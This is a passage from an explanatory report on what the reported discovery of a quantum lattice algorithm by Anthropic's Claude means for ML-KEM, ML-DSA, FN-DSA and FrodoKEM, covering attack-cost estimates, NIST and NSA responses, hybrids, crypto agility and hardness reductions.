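The best earlier attacks build on the LLL algorithm, which shortens one basis vector with another. They take a block of basis vectors, search for the shortest vector the block can produce, add it to the basis and move to the next block. Larger blocks lead to shorter vectors, but the work per block grows exponentially with the block's size. An attacker would need blocks of roughly 400 vectors to break ML-KEM-512.

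In 2021, Kyber's designers estimated that such an attack would take about 2^151 gates against the smallest version, 2^215 against the middle version and 2^287 against the largest. Dilithium's designers estimated 2^159, 2^217 and 2^285 for their three versions. By NIST's count, an AES-128 key search takes about 2^143. The attack estimates are rough, and Kyber's designers allowed for a range of about 2^135 to 2^165 for the smallest version. Researchers have continued to adjust and dispute the estimates, but CIRG still describes the earlier attacks as "already far beyond practical reach".

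CIRG published only a lower limit for Claude's algorithm. Breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44 with it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. The table compares this limit with the earlier attacks and with Shor's algorithm. In a detailed 2019 estimate, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå counted between two and three billion of the most demanding quantum operations to break a 2,048-bit RSA key with Shor's algorithm.

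| Target | Attack | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Shor's algorithm | about 2^31, quantum |
| ML-KEM-512 | Earlier classical attacks | about 2^151, classical |
| ML-DSA-44 | Earlier classical attacks | about 2^159, classical |
| ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44 | Claude's algorithm | far above 2^1000, quantum |

The rows count different kinds of operation, so the last one is even less favourable to an attacker than it looks. A quantum computer needs constant error correction, so each reliable operation takes a great deal of hardware and time. CIRG notes that quantum computation takes far more resources than classical computation of comparable scale.

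Otto points out that 2^1000 has 302 digits. A machine that performs 2^60 operations a second, about as many as the largest supercomputers, would complete about 2^119 operations in the age of the universe. Reaching 2^151 in that time would take about four billion such machines, and reaching 2^1000 would take 2^881 of them. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running times as longer than the life of the galaxy, which greatly understates them.

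CIRG's statement gives its limit without the calculation behind it, so outsiders can't check the number from the statement alone. But the gap is so wide that even a very large mistake would not change the conclusion. A more serious problem is that the number applies only to the algorithm in its present form, after some optimisation, and does not cover a better algorithm that someone might find later.

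### How a cost above 2^1000 fits the formula

At n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, a computation within reach of a well-funded attacker with ordinary computers. CIRG's estimate is so much higher because of the constant hidden in O(log n). If we write the running time as n^(c · log₂ n), then at n = 256 it becomes

```
256^(c · log₂ 256) = 256^(8c) = (2^8)^(8c) = 2^(64c)
```

CIRG put the required computation far above 2^1000. That would make 64c more than 1,000, so c would have to exceed 15 and could be much higher.

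At this size, c combines the algorithm's constants, the effect of the rank and the polynomial factors that the short formula omits, so it can differ between ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. It can't be used to predict the resources the algorithm needs at n = 512 or n = 1,024, because some of these components change with n.

The algorithm is still worth watching because c is in the exponent. Lowering c by just 1 would divide the number of operations at n = 256 by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, though the computation would still be enormous. To match the 2^151 operations of the earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512, researchers would have to reduce the exponent to less than a sixth of its present value. In the 2014 discrete logarithm case, the exponent fell by a little more than half, as the estimate went from 2^128 to 2^59. Even after a sixfold reduction, the attack would be impractical and would need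 a large quantum computer.

### Raising k instead of n

CIRG points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA gain security by raising the rank k, while the speed-up from Claude's algorithm appears as n grows. This matters to anyone choosing between the versions, because the rank is also in the exponent of the algorithm's running time. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 therefore makes both Claude's algorithm and the older attacks slower.

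Kyber's designers fixed n at 256 for practical reasons. Every security level can use the same code for multiplying polynomials, so a program that supports one level needs few changes to support another. Fixing n also makes a middle level possible. A single power-of-two ring can't have a size between 512 and 1,024, but three polynomials of 256 coefficients give 768.

CIRG's warning about slower growth in quantum security applies to a different way of enlarging the standards, keeping k = 2 and raising n. Claude's algorithm would become the best attack at some size, but CIRG does not say what size. ML-KEM and ML-DSA have no versions of this kind, so the result removes an option for future designs but does not weaken the existing versions.

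### FN-DSA

FN-DSA, the signature scheme based on NTRU, does gain security by raising n. Its two versions use n = 512 and n = 1,024, both with a lattice of rank 2. Its appeal is its small signatures, which take about 670 bytes at n = 512, compared with 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44.

FN-DSA is, at least in principle, more exposed to improvements in the algorithm than ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because its higher ring degree and low, fixed rank suit the algorithm best. There is also no published estimate of the resources needed to attack FN-DSA, because CIRG's figure covers only ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. CIRG names those two families as NIST's current structured-lattice standards, while FN-DSA is due to become FIPS 206.

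Ryan says the result does not break FN-DSA, since even a degree of 1,024 is far too small for the algorithm to outperform its rivals. But he also says cryptographers should reassess the key strengths of all three schemes, and more of that work remains for FN-DSA, since nobody has published even a lower limit like CIRG's for it.

### Anthropic's long-term confidence

Otto describes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long term, even though the company failed to turn the method into a practical threat. That failure is some evidence that the method is hard to turn into an attack, because Anthropic has the model that found the algorithm and had more time with it than anyone else.

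Lower long-term confidence matters more for encryption than for signatures. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's records over a connection protected by ML-KEM. An eavesdropper can store the traffic for thirty years and decrypt it if a practical attack appears. Switching to another scheme before then protects only new traffic. A signature on a software update only has to resist forgery while devices still accept the signing key. If an attack on ML-DSA seemed close, the publisher could move to another scheme and have devices reject the old key. This doesn't work for devices with the verification key built permanently into a chip, so their makers have to plan as far ahead as the hospital does.

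The threat of recorded traffic is also why ML-KEM is already used much more widely than ML-DSA. Ryan says it is used in web browsers including Chrome and Safari, most web servers, the messaging services Signal and iMessage, and SSH, which administrators use to control remote computers. Some organisations already use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

### NIST's statement of 3 December

NIST published a short statement two days after Ryan noted that it had not yet commented. NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also asked cryptographers to help it reconsider how long the older, quantum-vulnerable schemes will remain adequate.

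NIST's statement contains no technical details and no estimate of its own. Ryan had expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the result meant for the standards, but NIST responded in three days. NIST's confidence is consistent with CIRG's much more specific finding, but adds little independent evidence.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticises the statement for leaving out the most important questions. The statement names no algorithms, and the confidence it expresses seems to apply only to the lattice papers, not to the undisclosed weaknesses in older cryptography. This is a fair complaint about how NIST handled the week as a whole. But the lattice papers were what mattered to users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards.

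NIST's editorial board had approved the agency's plan for retiring the older schemes only six weeks earlier, on 21 October. The plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026) in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. In NIST's usage, people may still use a deprecated scheme but must accept some risk. Soghoian reports that the December statement promises a more aggressive timetable soon. NIST therefore reacted to that week's events by hurrying people towards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

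### Whether to keep migrating

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with vastly fewer operations than Claude's algorithm needs. An organisation that delays over doubts about lattices keeps using RSA or elliptic curves, whose known weakness is much worse.

Anthropic's position is similar. It was one of eight technology companies that endorsed the NSA's call for a faster transition on 2 December, according to Soghoian, and it has brought forward its own migration. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. The companies made these decisions partly because of the weaknesses in older cryptography, but the decisions also show that companies with early knowledge of the research are willing to depend on the new standards.

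Ryan, who writes for the security company Trail of Bits, is more cautious about changing anything. He advises those who already use the lattice schemes, "Right now, do nothing." He thinks people who hurry to replace keys or change settings are more likely to expose data through a mistake than to protect it from a quantum computer. Those still planning to deploy the schemes should watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies.

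Experience with ML-KEM supports his warning about mistakes. When Chrome turned on an early form of it by default in 2024, some connections failed because the larger keys no longer fitted into one network packet and badly written server software could not handle the split. Researchers also recovered private keys from some Kyber programs by measuring division times that depended on secret data. *CRYPTREC*, an evaluation of ML-KEM (Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues, 2026), therefore examines such leaks (side channels) as well as the mathematics. An attacker today is far more likely to break a careless implementation than to solve the lattice problem.

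Ryan's advice and NIST's mostly don't conflict, because they are for different people. A service that already uses ML-KEM has no reason to replace it, while one that still relies on RSA alone has good reason to move. They differ more on pace. Ryan wrote before the NSA and NIST called for speed, and he was answering questions about the lattice papers, not about weaknesses in older schemes. Soghoian shares his worry about moving too fast, even with those weaknesses in mind. He compares a rushed migration to the Y2K upgrade without its years of planning and testing, and warns that it could take important systems down. NIST's instruction to start with high-risk systems partly addresses this, since it lets organisations leave less important systems until they have tested the change.

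### Choosing the highest level

CIRG recommends that adopters use the highest security level each application can support. It gives no separate reason, but a larger security margin makes sense when the best attack may improve by an unknown amount. The extra polynomials used at higher levels increase the computation needed for both the older attacks and Claude's algorithm.

The largest version of ML-KEM adds a modest amount of data, exchanging 3,136 bytes in total compared with 1,568 for the smallest. The increase matters more for ML-DSA, because opening a secure web connection usually involves several signatures and public keys, and each ML-DSA-87 signature is 2,207 bytes longer than an ML-DSA-44 one. A small device on a slow radio link may not be able to handle the extra data, which is why CIRG included its qualification about what an application can support.

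Before the Lattice Papers, the NSA had already specified the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, in CNSA 2.0, its rules for classified and military systems. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that a deadline under those rules falls on 1 January. Trail of Bits does not tell existing users to move up a level now. Ryan only suggests preparing for a new key size or algorithm in case standards bodies deprecate the current one. For a new system, CIRG's advice has little downside and is the better choice. For a system already running at a lower level, moving up offers only a theoretical gain against any known attack, and the risk of mistakes that Ryan raises may outweigh it.

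### Hybrids, and what they protect against

A hybrid uses two schemes together so that an attacker has to break both. The most common hybrid on the web combines ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve method. The browser and server run both key exchanges and hash the two resulting shared secrets together to produce the connection's key, so an eavesdropper who learns only one secret can't compute the key. The elliptic-curve part adds just 32 bytes to what each side sends.

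Aaronson saw no imminent danger, partly because systems based on Module-LWE apparently aren't used in isolation. Pairing ML-KEM with elliptic-curve cryptography protects well against an unexpected classical attack on ML-KEM or a programming error in it, but not against Claude's algorithm. Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run that algorithm could use Shor's algorithm to break the elliptic-curve half with almost no effort by comparison.

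A hybrid protects against a better quantum attack on structured lattices only if both halves resist quantum computers and don't share the same weakness. CIRG similarly encourages hybrids of schemes "based on different mathematical foundations". For instance, ML-KEM could be combined with HQC, a non-lattice scheme that NIST has selected as a backup. This pair would require considerably more data than ML-KEM with X25519.

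Hybrids also add code and chances for error, and not everyone considers them worthwhile. The NSA said in its published answers about CNSA 2.0 that it trusted the suite's algorithms enough not to require hybrids. NIST allows them. Ivezic reports that the October plan confirms that hybrid key exchange can pass FIPS 140, the validation that US agencies require of cryptographic products. A buyer bound by federal rules can therefore follow CIRG's advice, at least for key exchange.

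### Making schemes replaceable

CIRG also recommends that designers build systems that let them replace a single scheme quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls this crypto agility, and defines it as what an organisation needs to change its algorithms without losing security or interrupting its work. Nobody knows whether improvements to the attack will ever threaten the standards, so it is sensible to prepare in a way that works whether or not they do.

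Web connections already have much of this flexibility. The browser sends a list of the key-exchange methods it supports, and the server picks one, so engineers can add a new method through a software update. They then have to remove the old method, or at least stop attackers from steering both sides towards the weaker option. Changing the signature scheme is much harder on a satellite or an industrial controller with a fixed verification key, and may mean replacing the hardware.

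CIRG and Trail of Bits agree most closely on this point, since Ryan also tells users to prepare for a change in the long term. Preparing is useful only if there is a suitable replacement, so CIRG urges NIST and other bodies to standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even less efficient ones. Aaronson, writing before the paper came out, went further and expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, accepting the larger keys that designers had tried to avoid.

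## What do the papers say about unstructured lattices?

CIRG writes that Anthropic's other three papers "strengthen the theoretical foundation" for cryptography based on unstructured lattices, but does not describe each result. The theoretical foundation of lattice cryptography consists mainly of hardness reductions, which are proofs that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some well-studied problem. Researchers usually strengthen it by tightening a reduction or extending it to more cases.

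### How a hardness reduction works

A reduction from problem P to problem Q is a method for solving P using any solver for Q. If P is hard, Q must be hard too, because otherwise the method would make P easy.

The toy case of LWE allows a simple reduction. Its three noisy equations were

```
 2·s₁ + 7·s₂ = 8    (mod 17)
11·s₁ + 4·s₂ = 1    (mod 17)
13·s₁ + 5·s₂ = 13   (mod 17)
```

Suppose someone has a solver that works for most secrets but fails on this one, (3, 5). We can randomize the secret by picking two random numbers, say (6, 9), and adding their contribution to each right-hand side. In the first row they contribute 2×6 + 7×9 = 75, or 7 modulo 17, so the 8 becomes 15. The other two right-hand sides become 1 and 0. The new equations have the secret (9, 14) and the same errors as before. If the solver returns (9, 14), subtracting (6, 9) gives (3, 5). If it fails again, we pick another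 pair.

So LWE can't be easy for most secrets and hard for a few. This is a small example of a worst-case-to-average-case reduction, in which a solver for random instances also solves the hardest ones. Regev's reduction is much stronger because it starts from short-vector problems on every lattice.

Tightness matters because a reduction may need to run the solver many times. Suppose solving P takes at least 2^128 operations and the reduction needs 2^40 runs of the solver for Q. The proof then guarantees only that each run takes at least about 2^88 operations, even if the best known attack on Q takes 2^128. A tighter reduction that needs 2^10 runs would raise the guarantee to 2^118.

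A broader reduction covers more lattices, or more choices of modulus, errors and secret. Regev's proof requires errors of at least about √N, where N is the number of unknowns. FrodoKEM, the best-known key-exchange scheme built on unstructured lattices, uses N = 640 in its smallest version. The proof would then require errors of at least about 25, but FrodoKEM's have a standard deviation of only 2.8. Its designers therefore rely on a variant of the proof that allows smaller errors but assumes that a less familiar lattice problem is hard. A broader reduction could make that assumption unnecessary.

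### Reductions at practical sizes

Daniel J. Bernstein argues in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, that people rely too much on the main lattice reductions, which are asymptotic. The largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024, and no known worst-case-to-average-case proof works for a lattice that small. Peikert once endorsed a claim that dimension 1,460 was enough for unstructured LWE. In 2023, Joel Gärtner showed that the claim was based on confusing an approximate lattice problem with an exact one. Gärtner also wrote out a complete proof and tried to minimize the required dimension, but it remained well above 10,000.

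FrodoKEM's largest version has N = 1,344, so avoiding structure doesn't solve this problem. At these sizes, a reduction is evidence that the general design is sound, but estimating how much computation an attack takes requires studying attacks. A tighter reduction would bring the required dimension closer to those used in practice. CIRG's short summary does not claim that Anthropic's papers close this gap.

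Bernstein also describes a case where a loose proof hid a real weakness. In the original FrodoKEM-640, the public key and a random 128-bit message determined each ciphertext. An attacker who had collected 2^40 ciphertexts sent to one key could guess a message, encrypt it and compare the result with all of them at once. About 2^88 guesses would be enough to decrypt one ciphertext, and an attacker with very large resources could make that many today. The designers have since added a random value, or salt, to each ciphertext, so each guess tests only one. The attack did not require solving a lattice problem, so a stronger theorem about LWE would not have prevented it.

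### What the failed searches show

Anthropic also searched for better classical attacks on mainstream lattice systems, and for better quantum attacks on the unstructured ones, and found none. CIRG considers these unsuccessful searches, together with the three supporting papers, "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured systems can withstand quantum computers.

The more likely a search was to find an attack if one existed, the more its failure should reassure us. Suppose, with invented numbers, we think there is a 10% chance that a serious and discoverable attack exists. If the search had a 50% chance of finding such an attack, its failure lowers our estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 5% chance, its failure lowers our estimate only to about 9.5%.

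Claude's record suggests that its search for an attack on unstructured lattices had more than a negligible chance of success. It had just found a quantum algorithm for module lattices that specialists had missed. An earlier model had found the July attack on HAWK and another on a reduced version of AES, each for roughly $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Anthropic has not published the cost of the search on unstructured lattices.

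But both of Claude's successes against lattices depended on symmetries that unstructured lattices lack, so those successes are weaker evidence that Claude would find an attack against unstructured lattices if one existed.

CIRG's phrase is fair as long as "meaningful" isn't taken to mean "strong". Anthropic's theorems are firmer evidence than its failed searches, because outsiders can check the theorems but can't check how hard Anthropic searched.

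### The September algorithm for LWE

Unstructured lattices have not been free of theoretical progress either. In September 2026, Hu and two colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China published an algorithm that tells LWE equations from random ones in provably subexponential time. It runs on an ordinary computer and builds on the method that Ducas, Engelberts and Loyer had used for SIS. It needs only slightly more than N equations and works for any distribution of the secret. Its time and memory both have the form

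```
2^(Θ(N / ln ln N))
```

where Θ means that the exponent is proportional to N / ln ln N for large N.

The theorem covers LWE with either narrow errors or a very large modulus. With narrow errors, the modulus q can grow like N^c for a fixed c > 1/2, but the errors must grow more slowly than every power of N. If the errors grow like a power of N, then q must be quasi-polynomial in N, which grows faster than any fixed power. The modulus must be prime in both cases.

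These conditions explain why the result does not undermine Regev's proof. Narrow errors are smaller than his proof requires, and with a very large modulus the proof relates LWE only to a much easier short-vector problem.

The improvement over exponential time is also extremely small. If constants are ignored, the exponent is divided by 10 only when ln ln N reaches 10, which requires N to have more than 9,500 digits.

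Hu and colleagues assume that the rows of the public matrix are independent. They state that their analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, because in Module-LWE one row determines many others. FrodoKEM is closer to their setting because it has unstructured rows and narrow errors, but its modulus is a power of two and the theorem requires a prime.

The attacks based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may also apply to unstructured lattices. Smart's document extends its method to plain LWE and to finding short vectors in general lattices, under further assumptions. These classical results don't contradict Anthropic's report, which is about its own search for attacks on cryptosystems.

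### Why FrodoKEM keys are larger

Like ML-KEM, FrodoKEM sends a short seed in place of its large public matrix. Its keys are still at least 12 times as large as ML-KEM's, because each multiplication yields much less without polynomials. In the toy encryption scheme, Bob combined some equations to hide one bit in one number. ML-KEM combines equations made of polynomials, so a single combination gives 256 coefficients, which can hide a 256-bit message with one bit in each.

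FrodoKEM gets only one number from each combination. To produce more, it uses eight secret vectors, and the sender makes eight combinations of the equations for each of them. This gives 64 numbers, which carry two bits each in the smallest version, or 128 bits in total. The public key therefore needs 8 × 640 numbers of 15 bits each, which take up 9,600 bytes, plus a 16-byte seed. The corresponding numbers in an ML-KEM-512 key are 2 × 256 numbers of 12 bits each, which take up 768 bytes, plus a 32-byte seed.

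The table uses the sizes in the schemes' specifications, including the salt in the current version of FrodoKEM. Each total is the size of one public key plus one ciphertext.

| Comparable task | ML-KEM public key | FrodoKEM public key | ML-KEM total | FrodoKEM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 key search | 800 bytes | 9,616 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 19,368 bytes |
| AES-192 key search | 1,184 bytes | 15,632 bytes | 2,272 bytes | 31,424 bytes |
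| AES-256 key search | 1,568 bytes | 21,520 bytes | 3,136 bytes | 43,216 bytes |

The key in the middle version of FrodoKEM fills about eleven ordinary network packets. A computer opening a connection usually sends about ten and then waits for a reply, so this version can add a round trip before a web page starts to load. FrodoKEM also takes more computation. Generating a key in the smallest version takes about 3.3 million multiplications, compared with several thousand for ML-KEM-512.

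In 2020, NIST described FrodoKEM as a possible conservative backup in case someone found an attack on structured lattices. It dropped the scheme from its competition in 2022, when it chose Kyber. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommends the two larger versions of FrodoKEM.

### The dispute over structure

Aaronson recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST chose its lattice schemes in 2022. He wanted to know why designers didn't accept larger keys in exchange for a problem less likely to admit a clever algorithm, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. His question is a good one for ordinary web browsing, where many pages are megabytes and an extra 30 kilobytes would make little difference. The extra data would matter a lot to a sensor on a slow radio link, or to a server that opens thousands of connections a second.

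Five months before the lattice papers, Bernstein based his warning on history. In 2009, Craig Gentry proposed a scheme for computing on encrypted data using ideal lattices, which have rank 1. A quantum computer can break the scheme in polynomial time when it uses the usual power-of-two ring. NewHope, Kyber's predecessor, also used rank 1. Kyber's designers moved to higher ranks in 2017, citing advances in attacks at rank 1. Bernstein asked whether the barrier between rank 1 and higher ranks would hold or be broken, as earlier barriers had been. Claude's algorithm has since broken it asymptotically.

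He also points to *On the concrete hardness gap between MLWE and LWE*, a February 2026 paper that reports saving a few bits in attacks on ML-KEM by using its module structure. Each bit saved halves the attacker's computation, so a few bits are a small gain against an attack that needs about 2^151 operations. The structure may already help an attacker slightly at the sizes people use, but Ryan's description of the most practical attacks as essentially ignoring it is still a good approximation.

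The best argument for structure is that it allows larger dimensions in the same space. ML-KEM-1024 has dimension 1,024 and a public key of 1,568 bytes. In FrodoKEM's smallest format, a key of that size would allow only a dimension of about 100, which is far too small to be secure. Larger dimensions matter because attacks on lattices in general keep improving. Bernstein notes that a 2010 paper proposed dimension 256 and estimated that breaking it would take about 2^150 operations. Many small improvements to the attacks have since made dimension 256 far less secure than that, and two more papers claimed speed-ups in late 2025.

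This argument works when space is scarce, but otherwise a designer can choose a large dimension and do without the structure. Bernstein doesn't present FrodoKEM as a safe alternative, though, and he recommends keeping an elliptic-curve layer alongside any post-quantum scheme. That layer wouldn't stop an attacker with a large quantum computer, so Aaronson's remedy better suits the threat that Claude's algorithm raises. The case for it is strongest for data that must stay secret for decades.

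### The call for more diverse standards

CIRG wants diversity in future standards, "even at some cost in efficiency", and FrodoKEM would provide part of it. FrodoKEM would survive an attack that depends on the algebra of module lattices, but a much better way to find short vectors in general lattices would weaken both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM.

Only schemes that don't use lattices can protect against an attack of the second kind. For signatures, NIST already has SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, more than three times the size of ML-DSA-44's. For key exchange, the smallest version of HQC sends about 6,700 bytes in total, roughly a third as much as FrodoKEM-640. HQC relies on the difficulty of correcting errors in a random-looking code, but it uses its own cyclic structure to keep its keys small, so Aaronson's question applies to it too.

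Classic McEliece uses codes without that cyclic structure and is based on a 1978 design that has held up well against decades of attacks. Its smallest public key is 261,120 bytes, far too large to send with every web connection, but its ciphertexts are only about 100 bytes. It suits systems that can install a public key once and use it for years.
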